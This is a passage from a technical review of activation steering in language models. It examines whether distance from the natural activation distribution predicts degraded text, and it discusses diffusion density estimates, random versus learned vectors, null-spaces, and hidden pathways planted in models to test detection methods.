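For Llama-1B, the diffusion model is much closer to the real distribution than the autoencoder is. For Llama-8B, its advantage is much smaller. But Fréchet distance can't show whether either diffusion model has learned any non-Gaussian structure, because a plain Gaussian with the correct mean and covariance would score close to the sampling error, better than both diffusion models.

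Plots of the first two principal components are weaker evidence still. After about 20 generation steps, generated activations for Llama-8B were hard to tell from real ones in these plots, but so were the autoencoder's reconstructions, even though their Fréchet distance was higher.

The most useful check is to put the activations back into the language model and measure how much its prediction loss rises. Luo and colleagues mixed real activations half and half with noise, then restored them with the diffusion model. In Llama-8B, the loss rose by 0.051, against 0.198 for the autoencoder. This shows that the restored activations still work in context, although they started with half of the original signal. Running the same test with a fitted Gaussian would show how much the diffusion model's extra flexibility helps.

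A model like this can also assign a density to a single activation. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) describes the calculation for a similar model of brain recordings. In Luo and colleagues' notation it is

$$\log p(z_0) = \log p_{\text{noise}}(z_1) + \int_0^1 \nabla\cdot\hat{u}(z_t,t)\,dt$$

$\hat{u}$ is the network's predicted direction. The calculation follows these predictions from the activation to the noise, finds how probable that noise is, and adds a term for how much nearby points spread apart along the way. Tightly packed activations must spread a lot to become noise, so they get a high density.

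An activation can have high density under the natural distribution and still be atypical. If natural activations followed a 100-dimensional standard Gaussian, density would be highest at the mean, yet the activations would nearly always be about 10 units away from it. Typicality tests therefore check whether an activation's log density is close to the usual value for natural activations, which flags densities that are too high as well as too low. Mahalanobis distance needs the same correction because it is zero at the mean, which makes an activation there look perfectly natural.

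The learned density may also be least reliable for strong steering. *Geometry over Density* (2026), which studies images, warns that a diffusion model's estimates are unreliable on inputs far from its training data. Luo and colleagues suggest that their model's training loss could flag unusual activations but don't test this. They use the model mainly to move steered activations back toward natural ones.

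### Which activations count as natural

All of these scores also depend on the reference set. Vogels and colleagues use activations from the last token of each prompt and avoid answer tokens, where activations may be distributed differently. But they then apply the resulting limit while the model generates its answer, so a generated token's activation could exceed the limit just because of its position.

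Luo and colleagues train on activations from every position except the marker that begins each document, where activations are enormous. Their texts are web pages, which rarely include the formatting markers in chat prompts, but operators often steer chat models. When the group moved their diffusion model from the base version of Llama-8B to the chat version, the rise in prediction loss grew from 0.051 to 0.086. They tested both on web text, so this measures the effect of changing the language model but not of switching to chat conversations.

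The diffusion model also scores each token's activation without the preceding text, so it can only measure marginal naturalness. An activation copied from a French novel into an English contract should get a normal score if the reference texts include French. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances have the same limitation when researchers pool activations from unrelated texts. Measuring conditional naturalness would require reference activations from similar contexts, and for a long or unusual prompt there may be too few to estimate even a mean and covariance.

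## Does a larger measured shift predict worse text?

Raising the coefficient increases both the shift and the damage to the text, so a good test has to keep the coefficient fixed and vary the vector's direction, the layer or the prompt. It would measure the shift where the vector is added and score the text separately. So far researchers have mostly run parts of this experiment.

### Sweeps that track shift and quality together

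The most detailed sweeps come from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, by Herbster and colleagues. They gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B standing instructions to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered them back toward honesty or compassion. They scaled each vector so that a coefficient of 1 moves an activation by the average difference between activations on texts with the trait and texts without it.

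They compared plain addition, at coefficients from 1 to 5, with two methods that change only the tokens on the wrong side of a boundary between the two groups. The target method moves such a token to a fixed position along the steering direction. The mirror method reflects it across the boundary, so a token just short of the boundary barely moves. The table gives each method's judged coherence, out of 100, at its best setting when steering all tokens.

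| Model and trait | No steering | Addition | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honesty | 94 | 89 | 87 | 89 |
| Llama, compassion | 88 | 87 | 91 | 95 |
| Qwen, honesty | 94 | 93 | 92 | 93 |
| Qwen, compassion | 91 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Addition moved activations much further along the steering direction than the target and mirror methods. For honesty in Qwen, its best coefficient was 5, the highest tried, which put activations about 50 standard deviations beyond the mean for honest texts. The other two methods reached at most about 15, yet coherence was almost the same. These are standard deviations of whole-response averages, so they overstate how unusual each token is. The researchers accepted only settings that kept at least 90% of the coherence of a model with honest or compassionate instructions, so the scores in the table were bound to be fairly close. Still, activations can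 evidently move very far by this measure while the writing stays good.

Cross-entropy didn't rise consistently with the shift either. The group gave the unsteered model honest or compassionate instructions this time and used it to score the first 50 tokens of each steered answer. In Llama, the projection and the size of the change both grew with the coefficient under addition. For compassion, however, cross-entropy was lowest near the best coefficient, 2. A dismissive answer is improbable under compassionate instructions, so steering toward compassion can make the text more predictable before stronger steering damages it. For honesty, cross-entropy rose at higher coefficients. Under the target and mirror methods, cross-entropy was lowest near the best setting for both traits, while the size of the change stayed fairly constant.

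Fifty tokens are also too few to show whether an answer breaks down later. When the group steered Llama toward compassion by addition, average response length rose from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at coefficients of 4 and above. The group capped responses at 1,024 tokens, so most of these must have reached or nearly reached the cap. Steering Llama toward honesty left response length about the same, and addition didn't lengthen Qwen's responses for either trait.

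Two of the group's other comparisons come closer to a proper test because they hold the coefficient fixed. At layer 29 of Llama, with a coefficient of 2, adding the compassion vector to every token gave a coherence of 87, while adding it only to generated tokens gave 93. For the same text, the shift at a generated token is identical in both cases, because changing earlier tokens at layer 29 affects generated tokens only in later layers. The lower score must therefore involve the steered prompt tokens, which a distance measured at generated tokens would not reflect.

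The group also ran ten-turn conversations about emotional distress. Under addition, the projection stayed high and constant, but coherence declined. The share of repeated four-word sequences within a response rose from about 4% to about 18% by the ninth turn. A constant shift can't by itself explain text that keeps getting worse, so something else must build up over the conversation. One candidate is the repetitive text from earlier turns, which the model reads before writing its next answer.

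### A curve that fits without a measured distance

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu and colleagues model the link between distance and damage mathematically. For each question, they take two prepared answers, one showing the trait and the other its opposite, and calculate the probability of each under the steered model. They use the ratio of the two probabilities to measure preference and the sum to measure utility, which is meant to represent general competence, and they express both as log-odds. If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1, the preference log-odds are $\log(0.3/0.1) = 1.10$ and the utility log-odds are $\log(0.4/0.6) = -0.41$.

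Their model assumes that natural activations lie on or near a manifold, and that a validity function $V$, between 0 and 1, describes how reliably later layers can process an activation. They assume that validity never increases with distance from the manifold, that average validity falls as steering gets stronger in either direction, and that this fall causes most of the loss of capability. For positive coefficients they give average validity the form

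$$D(\alpha) = \left(1+\frac{(\alpha-\alpha_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the coefficient at which the steered activation is supposed to meet the manifold, $L$ controls how quickly validity falls on either side, and $p$ controls the shape of the tail. All three parameters take separate values for negative coefficients. With $\alpha_0=0$, $L=100$ and $p=1$, validity is 0.5 at a coefficient of 10, 0.2 at 20 and 0.1 at 30. The model predicts utility log-odds of $\beta D(\alpha)+b$, where $\beta$ and $b$ are constants. The prediction for preference has an extra term that grows with the coefficient, so preference rises almost linearly at first and then bends as validity falls.

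The curves fit well across seven kinds of intervention in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with an average $R^2$ of 0.98 or 0.99 for utility and between 0.94 and 0.99 for preference. When the group refitted the curves to separate test questions, most $R^2$ values stayed above 0.95, although one preference fit fell to 0.70. This refitting shows that the formula can describe the new data, but it doesn't test whether the original curves predict it.

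However, Xu and colleagues never measure the distance to the manifold. They estimate $\alpha_0$ and $L$ from the same output probabilities that the curve is meant to explain. Their formula for utility has eight adjustable numbers, and the data have a simple shape that many smooth functions could match, with a peak near zero, a decline on each side and flat ends. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that very strong steering makes the next-token probabilities converge to fixed values, which already implies the flat ends without any manifold. The good fit is therefore consistent with the off-distribution explanation, but it would be just as good if the damage had another cause.

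In the fits, utility sometimes improved under slight steering, and the group suggests that the unsteered activation may not lie exactly on the "utility manifold". This is awkward for their first assumption, that ordinary activations lie on or near the manifold because the model produces them naturally. If utility is highest somewhere else, the fitted manifold describes the activations that make the prepared answers most probable, which may not be the natural ones.

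The same formula fits interventions that change the model's weights. Xu and colleagues tested direct weight edits and LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix, and multiplied each change by a coefficient. Although a weight change shifts activations differently for each input and additive steering always adds the same vector, the curves look much alike. The group takes this as support for a common mechanism, but it could equally mean that most interventions produce a curve of this shape when scaled up far enough, whatever path the activations take.

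Utility is also a weak measure of text quality because it tracks the probability of two prepared answers, so it falls if the steered model would write a good third answer. The group also trained steering vectors, called SPLIT, which scored higher than the alternatives on a combined rating of concept, instruction-following and fluency. In Gemma, SPLIT scored 1.65 out of 2, against 1.56 for the next-best vector. But the training objective rewards preference and the probability of both answers, with no term for distance, so the improvement doesn't show that staying near a manifold helps.

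In the group's account, $L$ is large when the steering direction runs along the manifold and small when it cuts across it. A direct test would measure how fast distance from the manifold grows along each vector, using activations alone, and check whether those measurements predict the fitted values of $L$.

### Vectors of equal length

Random vectors provide the strongest evidence against a simple link between the size of the shift and the quality of the text. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, steered Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with difference-of-means vectors for two kinds of deception, fabrication and omission. Some vectors came from cases where the prompt told the model to deceive, and others from cases where the model deceived without being told to. All the vectors had length one, and Luikham added them at every token in layers 19 to 32. The table shows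 how well the steered model predicted WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, at the two strongest settings.

| Vector | Perplexity at −1.5 | Perplexity at +1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.81 | 4.81 |
| Random, six draws | 5.67–5.85 | 5.81–6.09 |
| Learned from the last prompt token | 13.4–17.9 | 14.1–15.9 |
| Learned from response tokens | 64–1,313 | 36–11,146 |

Random vectors barely hurt the model's predictions of ordinary text, while some learned vectors of the same length made those predictions useless. But at a coefficient of −1, the random vectors still turned an average of 35% of a small set of fabricated answers into honest ones, compared with 86% and 97% for the two learned vectors that Luikham tested this way.

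The comparison may be unequal because Luikham steered fourteen layers at once. Fourteen unit vectors pointing the same way add up to a length of 14, but fourteen independent random ones add up to only about 3.7, the square root of 14. Learned vectors from neighbouring layers probably point in similar directions, and Luikham doesn't specify whether each random draw was shared across the layers, so part of the gap between learned and random vectors could come from the learned additions building up more. That seems less likely to explain the gap between the two kinds of learned vector, which was as large as 16 against 11,146.

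The random result matters because a random step usually has a larger Mahalanobis distance than a learned one. Suppose activations vary independently along $d$ axes with variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$. A step of length $\alpha$ in a direction $s$ of length one has a squared Mahalanobis length of

$$\alpha^2\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{s_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

On average, a random direction spreads its squared length evenly over the axes, so each $s_i^2$ has an expected value of $1/d$ and the expected sum is the mean of the reciprocals $1/\lambda_i$. Narrow axes have the largest reciprocals, so they contribute the most to this mean. For example, suppose 10 axes have variance 100 and 90 have variance 1. The table gives the Mahalanobis length of a 10-unit step.

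| Direction of the step | Share of squared length on wide axes | Mahalanobis length |
|---|---|---|
| Along one wide axis | 100% | 1.0 |
| Random, but following the natural variances | 92% | 3.0 |
| Half on wide axes, half on narrow ones | 50% | 7.1 |
| Fully random | 10% | 9.5 |

A difference-of-means vector also has some built-in protection. If a share $\rho$ of the reference texts show the trait, the gap between the two groups itself adds variance along $v$. The covariance of the whole set is the average covariance within the groups, $\Sigma_w$, plus $\rho(1-\rho)vv^\top$. Inverting this sum gives

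$$v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v = \frac{k}{1+\rho(1-\rho)k} < \frac{1}{\rho(1-\rho)}, \qquad k = v^\top\Sigma_w^{-1}v$$

If the two groups have equal numbers of texts, the right-hand side is 4, so adding the whole of $v$ moves an activation by less than two standard deviations. If only 1% of the reference texts show the trait, the limit rises to about ten standard deviations. The limit does not apply to a random vector of the same length.

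Luikham didn't measure Mahalanobis distance, and a learned vector can still point along axes where activations vary little. But if the random vectors moved activations further from the model's natural distribution than the learned vectors did, as they usually do, then the larger shift did far less harm. Turner and colleagues' coherent completions under long random vectors also suggest that a larger shift need not produce worse text. Defending the explanation would then require a different measure of distance, one that gives more weight to the directions later layers use.

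Reversing a vector's sign also keeps its length the same. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two chat models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, toward and away from six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones. Coherence collapsed sooner and more steeply when they amplified a persona than when they suppressed it. They describe amplification as steering in out-of-distribution directions, but they infer this from the kind of behaviour it produces.

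Whether measured distance predicts the difference in coherence between amplifying and suppressing a persona depends on the reference texts. Suppose an operator adds $3v$ to activations without the persona and subtracts $3v$ from activations with it. If the reference set contains equal numbers of both, its mean lies halfway between the groups, and the two steered averages end up $2.5v$ from it on opposite sides. Their Mahalanobis distances are then equal and wouldn't predict the difference. If the reference set contains only answers without the persona, the amplified average ends up $3v$ from its mean and the suppressed one only $2v$. Using only those answers fits the off-distribution explanation, but researchers would need to justify that choice before seeing which direction does more damage.

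### Plateaus and sensitive directions

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, predicted that real activations would sit on plateaus, where a small change in any direction hardly affects the output. They also predicted that a change toward a feature's direction would affect the output more than other changes of the same size. To test these predictions, which bear on a related question, they altered the last token's activation early in GPT-2 small and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical.

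*Characterizing Stable Regions in the Residual Stream of LLMs*, by Janiak and colleagues (2024), reports a similar pattern, which it describes as stable regions with sensitive boundaries. Similar prompts tend to share a region, and activations in the same region lead to similar next-token predictions. The regions become better defined with more training and in larger models. If this holds for steering, the output shouldn't worsen steadily with distance. A short step across a boundary could change the output sharply, even between two natural activations, while a long step within a region could have almost no effect.

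Some of this evidence supports the view that models handle natural activations differently from artificial ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* found that even its most realistic artificial activations lacked the plateaus around real ones, where small disturbances have little effect. A steered activation might also lose this protection while looking normal by simple measures.

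Sparse autoencoders reconstruct real activations with small errors, and Gurnee (2024) reported that these errors changed GPT-2's output much more than random changes of the same length. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found that this surprising gap arose because random changes were a poor comparison. They also found flaws in some comparison directions from the earlier plateau experiments, which involved subtracting the original activation. Moving from $x$ toward another activation $y$ gives $(1-t)x+ty$, which weakens the original content as well as adding something new.

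Their improved baseline draws its random directions from the covariance of real activations and doesn't use the original activation. They altered the residual stream at layer 6 of GPT-2 small by up to 101 units, for about two million tokens. Two real activations at that layer are about 82 units apart on average. Compared with this baseline, the autoencoder errors no longer looked unusually harmful.

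The improved baseline must therefore change the output more than ordinary random directions do. Yet in the worked example, a direction that follows the natural variances has a Mahalanobis length of 3.0, compared with 9.5 for a fully random one. So the more natural change had the larger effect, as it apparently did in Luikham's experiment. This is probably because natural variation carries the information that later layers use, which a random direction mostly misses.

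*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) separates direction from length more cleanly by rotating the activation toward a chosen direction while keeping its length constant, so a longer activation can't explain the result. It compares contrastive steering vectors and autoencoder features with principal components and random directions, and describes models as more sensitive along some directions than others.

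However, none of these experiments directly measures whether the text gets worse. KL divergence rises whenever the prediction changes, even when the change is sensible, as when replacing an activation for "Paris" with one for "Rome" should change the next word. To test the explanation, researchers would need to have the altered model continue generating text and score the quality of that text.

### Genesis Steering and Mahalanobis distance

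In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) use Mahalanobis distance in a theoretical argument for building steering vectors from a model's own fine-tuning data. They assume that the density of natural activations depends only on their Mahalanobis distance from the mean, and that refusals and compliant answers are separated by a flat boundary perpendicular to one of the distribution's principal axes. Under those assumptions, the difference of means points along that axis, which is the shortest way across the boundary in Euclidean distance.

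It is also the shortest path in Mahalanobis distance, because the two kinds of shortest path coincide on a principal axis. But that path could still be a large Mahalanobis step, since the theorem holds even if activations hardly vary along the axis. The proof also covers only reaching the boundary, so it implies nothing about fluency.

Their experiments come close to the comparison the explanation needs. The group scaled every vector to length one, added or subtracted it at layer 16 over the same range of coefficients, and counted the prompts whose answers degenerated at one or more coefficients. The vectors differed in the refusals and compliant answers used to build them. The group ranked these examples by several scores that estimate whether a model saw a text in training, and built vectors from the 128 highest-ranked or 128 lowest-ranked examples of each kind.

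In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of prompts lost to degeneration ranged from 2.6% to 40.9%, depending on the vector. The most damaging vector also steered worst, so its effect on the trait can't explain the damage. In Tülu-3-8B, which has the same base model and public fine-tuning data, no selected vector lost more than 4.7%. Bodin and colleagues suggest that the losses in Llama reflect a stronger displacement, but at a given coefficient the Llama vectors all moved activations by the same Euclidean distance. A larger Mahalanobis distance could account for the losses, but *Genesis Steering* doesn't report that distance for these vectors, so it doesn't link a smaller distance to better text.

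### The answer depends on how quality is measured

A distance could predict one kind of damage but not another. Izawa and colleagues found that coherence could collapse while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, stayed within 0.5% of its usual level for every persona except one that makes the model invent facts. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, fell modestly, but coherence collapsed at smaller coefficients.

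Herbster and colleagues found the reverse. When they steered Llama with honesty by plain addition, coherence still scored 89, but MMLU accuracy at the same setting had already dropped about 13 points from 82.2%. With compassion, coherence scored 87 and accuracy had dropped about 7 points. At higher coefficients for compassion, accuracy fell below 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The results probably differ because Herbster and colleagues steered every token, including the exam question, while Izawa and colleagues steered only the response, so their model read the question normally and produced only a short answer under steering.

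The target method lost even more accuracy under honesty steering, about 16 points, despite its smaller shift on the honesty prompts. In Llama, tokens from neutral questions often fell on the dishonest side of the boundary, so the method moved them although they needed no correction. A shift measured on one set of texts may therefore be a poor predictor of damage on another.

Perplexity is also an unreliable guide to fluency. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning in base and chat versions of four models. A separate model measured the perplexity of the generated text, and a larger model judged its fluency. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and fluency was 0.

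Repetition explains much of this. One steered model wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. After a few repetitions each next word is easy to predict, so perplexity is low although the text is useless. Fine-tuned models often produced fluent but unusual writing, which has high perplexity. The share of distinct words tracked fluency much better than perplexity did, with a correlation of 0.81. Repetition lowers that share from 6 words out of 10 in one carrot sentence to 6 out of 100 in ten copies.

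The correlation of 0 comes from comparing different methods and models, so perplexity might predict text quality better when only the strength of one vector varies. Izawa and colleagues looked at this case, using the unsteered model to score the generated text. In Llama, perplexity roughly followed the loss of coherence. In Qwen, it rose by similar amounts in both steering directions, even though coherence collapsed much faster in one.

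Luikham's perplexity figures avoid the problem with repetition because they measure how well the steered model predicts fixed human text. But they don't always agree with coherence scores. At a coefficient of +1.5, the vector with a perplexity of 11,146 still scored 76 for coherence on prompts that tempted the model to deceive. At −1.5, the same vector had a much lower perplexity, 1,313, but scored only 56 for coherence on those prompts. The judge also scored damaged text higher than a human reader did, averaging 50 to the human's 24 on answers the judge scored below 90. Luikham reports coherence only for the learned vectors, so the evidence that random ones are nearly harmless shows how well the model predicts Wikipedia articles under them, but not how well it writes.

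## When leaving the distribution is harmless and when it is not

Adding a long random vector to a model's activations can leave its predictions almost unchanged, while adding a learned vector of the same length ruins them. This makes sense if later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. Grant, Han and colleagues use this idea in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* to distinguish two kinds of departure from the natural distribution, which they call divergence. Divergence is harmless when it doesn't affect later computation and pernicious when it activates parts of the network that natural inputs leave inactive.

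### Changes that later layers ignore

The null-space of a weight matrix $W$ is the set of changes that the matrix turns into zero:

$$\mathcal{N}(W) = \{v : Wv = 0\}$$

Adding a vector $v$ to an activation $h$ does not change the output of a linear map $W$ if $Wv = 0$, because $W(h+v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$. Suppose an activation has two numbers and $W = (1, 1)$, so the output is their sum. The activation (3, 2) gives 5. Adding (10, −10) gives (13, −8), which still sums to 5, although the step is 14.1 units long. Adding (1, 1) instead changes the sum to 7 with a step of only 1.4 units.

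In a transformer, normalisation weakens this protection. RMSNorm divides (3, 2) by 2.55 and (13, −8) by 10.8, so their coordinates sum to 1.96 and 0.46 instead of 5. The step is in the matrix's null-space, but it lengthens the activation, which makes the output after normalisation about three quarters smaller.

Grant and colleagues therefore define a wider behavioural null-space for any computation $\psi$, which can include normalisation and all the later layers:

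$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{v : \psi(x+v) = \psi(x)\ \text{for every } x \in X\}$$

The definition depends on $X$, the set of activations under consideration, so a vector that does not change the output for one set may change it for another.

Unfamiliar combinations of feature values can be harmless too. Suppose two features always have the same value, between 1 and 10, and later layers use only the sign of the second. An activation with values 9 and 1 never occurs naturally, but it produces the same output as 9 and 9.

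### How much do real models ignore?

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, measured how small changes travel through three language models. They computed each layer's Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a slight change in each input number affects each output number. They then multiplied the Jacobians together to trace a change to the end of the network. They summarised the product by its effective rank, which would be 10 if the network passed on ten directions equally strongly and blocked the rest.

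For changes at the start of the model, the effective rank was 6.7 out of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, 5.9 in Gemma 4 E4B, and about 42 in OLMo 3 7B. Before training, OLMo's was about 326, so most of the narrowing is learned. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) also reports that a few directions account for most of the downstream effect.

This could explain why random vectors do so little damage, since nearly all of their length lies in directions with weak effects. But if the network passes on one direction at a hundredth of the strength of another, a step 100 times as long in the weaker direction has the same effect by this estimate. The Jacobian also describes only small changes, and the effective rank depends on the depth of the site. For changes just before Llama's last layer, it was about 436.

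Models' error correction protects less against steps along steering directions than against steps in most other directions. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared steps along one difference-of-means direction with steps split between two. If only step length mattered, both would start to affect later layers strongly at the same size. The response they fitted across six models implies that, when the two directions are equally sensitive, an evenly split step must be about 5% larger to have that effect. Random directions showed almost no such difference.

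A steering vector that works changes the output, so only part of it can lie in the behavioural null-space. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many different vectors therefore steer equally well. When they added random vectors of length one, perpendicular to the steering vector, the scores for traits such as politeness barely changed. But when they made the perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector, it shifted the next-token scores by 54% to 105% as much as the steering vector had. An addition can therefore disturb the model's predictions without changing a trait score.

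Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimated the size of the null-space by counting directions in which natural activations hardly vary, but such a direction isn't necessarily in the null-space. Later layers may ignore it, or steering along it may activate a part of the network that no natural input has ever activated.

### Pathways that natural inputs leave silent

Grant and colleagues demonstrate the second possibility with a tiny network. It receives an activation $(a, b, c, d)$ and passes it to three units:

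$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\ b - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \max(0,\ a + b - c - d)$$

The network chooses class A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero, and class B otherwise. Natural activations for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference of means from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
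|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: either one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) plus the vector | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) plus the vector | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering changes both answers to A, and the totals match those of natural A activations. But (0, 0, 1, 0) reaches A entirely through unit 3, which is never active on natural inputs, whereas (0, 0, 1, 1) uses unit 1, as one of the natural A activations does. The same vector with the same coefficient can therefore act through a normal pathway on one input and a hidden one on another.

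A hidden pathway may affect the output only later. Grant and colleagues add a class C, whose score is the output of unit 3 plus a number set by the context, minus 1. When the context number is 0.5, steering (0, 0, 1, 0) still produces the answer A. When it is 0.9, the answer becomes C, which no natural activation would produce at that value. They call this a dormant behavioural change. Operators who test a vector on a few short prompts could easily miss such a change, because a long answer takes the model through many contexts.

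Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report any divergence outside the null-space and test their interventions in different contexts. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), which studies failures in merged models, follows this advice. Its edits preserved 92% to 99% of the tokens in the continuations, but it still reports the size of the displacement, because an edit may have dormant effects even when behaviour doesn't change.

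### Harm depends on the claim

Suppose an honesty vector produces honest, well-written answers through a pathway the model never normally uses. This is harmless if an operator claims only that the vector makes the answers honest, but it undermines a researcher's claim that the vector reveals how the model normally represents honesty. Even a null-space step can mislead researchers. Adding (10, −10) in the first example preserves the sum but changes both numbers, which matters to anyone studying them separately. Grant and colleagues therefore argue that no single list of harmless divergences can serve every claim.

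Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, show that steering can be effective while being far from recreating a natural state. They gave a Qwen model a past-tense task and a Llama model an English-to-Spanish translation task, both with the answers in the worked examples shuffled, then tried to restore the correct behaviour by changing the last token's activation.

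| Intervention | Share of reference effect, Qwen | Share of reference effect, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation from an unshuffled prompt at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the steering vector at full size | 54% | 82% |
| Add it at the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The reference effect comes from copying the unshuffled prompt's activations at that layer and every later one. The full-size vectors were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' activations in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. They steered well without reproducing the natural activation, which had almost no effect when copied alone. But Shih and colleagues picked one setting per model where steering was strong, and the natural task information may be spread over several tokens.

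### How often interventions diverge

One common intervention takes some coordinates from one activation and the rest from another. Grant and colleagues prove that if natural activations fill a disc, this intervention must eventually produce an activation outside it. For example, if the disc has radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 units from the centre. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes always contain the combined activations.

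The proof shows that divergence can happen, but not how often. If activations filled the disc evenly and we combined random pairs, only about 9.5% of the results would fall outside it. The proof also concerns swapping coordinates, whereas additive steering can push activations out of any bounded region if the coefficient is large enough.

Like mean-difference vectors, sparse-autoencoder reconstructions and distributed alignment search (DAS) left language-model activations further from natural ones than two natural samples are from each other, as measured by Earth Mover's distance. DAS learns new coordinates for the activation and swaps some of them between prompts to test whether they hold a particular variable.

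These methods often produce the expected behaviour even when activations diverge, so divergence alone doesn't make them fail. Grant and colleagues did find a link between divergence and failure in small synthetic networks. Across 30 training runs, learned coordinates that caused more divergence were also less accurate on new classes, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. However, the runs used three different training objectives, which could have affected both divergence and accuracy.

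### Planting pathways in real models

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which successful interventions depend on hidden pathways. Liu and Chen avoided this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting the pathways themselves. They used GPT-2 small (124M parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the agreement task, the model continues phrases like "The keys near the cabinet" with "is" or "are". In the gender task, it continues phrases like "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

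Each altered model had 24 planted units, which compute

$$a(x) = \max(0,\ u \cdot x - b)$$

where $x$ is the normalised input to a later feed-forward block and $u$ is a fixed direction. Liu and Chen set the threshold $b$ slightly above the highest value of $u \cdot x$ on any benchmark prompt. If that maximum is 4 and the threshold is 4.2, a natural input always gives zero, but an intervention that raises the value to 5.2 gives an output of 1. Half the units use directions in which activations vary widely, so an intervention can trigger them by overshooting. The others use directions with very little natural variation.

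The planted units influence the answer in one of four ways. They can write to the residual stream directly, drive one existing neuron, or spread their influence over 64 neurons. The fourth way, which is the hardest to detect, is to spread it over 128 neurons and keep each one within its natural range, so only the combination is unusual.

Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions. Some replaced a whole activation, some added difference-of-means vectors with coefficients up to 5, and others used directions learned by DAS. They then switched off the planted pathways and counted a successful intervention as a wrong-mechanism success if it no longer produced the right answer.

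Overshooting often triggered the pathways. With a DAS direction applied at up to four times its normal strength, the pathways supplied most of the decision in 31% to 77% of gender successes and 2% to 24% of agreement successes, excluding the version that keeps every neuron in range. The direction was learned on the unmodified model, so its training could not have favoured the pathways.

### Distance fails to identify the wrong mechanism

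Liu and Chen scored each detection method by AUROC, the probability that it gives a random wrong-mechanism success a higher score than a random genuine one. Suppose two wrong-mechanism successes score 5 and 2, and two genuine ones score 4 and 1. The wrong-mechanism score is higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. If the value is below 0.5, the method tends to score genuine successes higher than wrong-mechanism ones.

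The tests covered nearest-neighbour, local-plane and Mahalanobis distances at the site of the intervention. They also covered a method from Grant and colleagues that adds the part of the activation outside the local plane to other natural activations and checks whether the output changes.

Their own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, records the range of each later neuron's activation in natural runs that end with the same answer. It then repeats the intervention with each neuron held within that range and measures how much the model's preference for the answer falls. If the usual margin is 4, and holding the neurons in range cuts the margin from 6 to 1, the score is the drop of 5 divided by 4, or 1.25.

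| Detection method | Pathways | Gender AUROC | Agreement AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour or local-plane distance | All | 0.21–0.46 | 0.20–0.62 |
| Mahalanobis distance | All | 0.32–0.73 | 0.28–0.82 |
| Grant and colleagues' test | All | 0.23–0.86 | 0.46–0.87 |
| Holding neurons in range | Visible in single neurons | 0.82–0.94 | 0.88–1.00 |
| Holding neurons in range | Every neuron stays in range | 0.39–0.70 | 0.63–0.94 |

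On the gender task, nearest-neighbour and local-plane distances did worse than guessing for every model, because the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can let a small, ordinary-looking change alter the answer, while the normal mechanism often needs a larger one.

Distance did better when the analysis included failed interventions and measured whether the pathways supplied most of the decision, with nearest-neighbour AUROC ranging from 0.53 to 0.84. This comparison is closer to the steering question because steering that ruins the text also counts as a failure. Larger departures seem more likely to activate planted pathways, but distance can't reliably show which successes depend on them.

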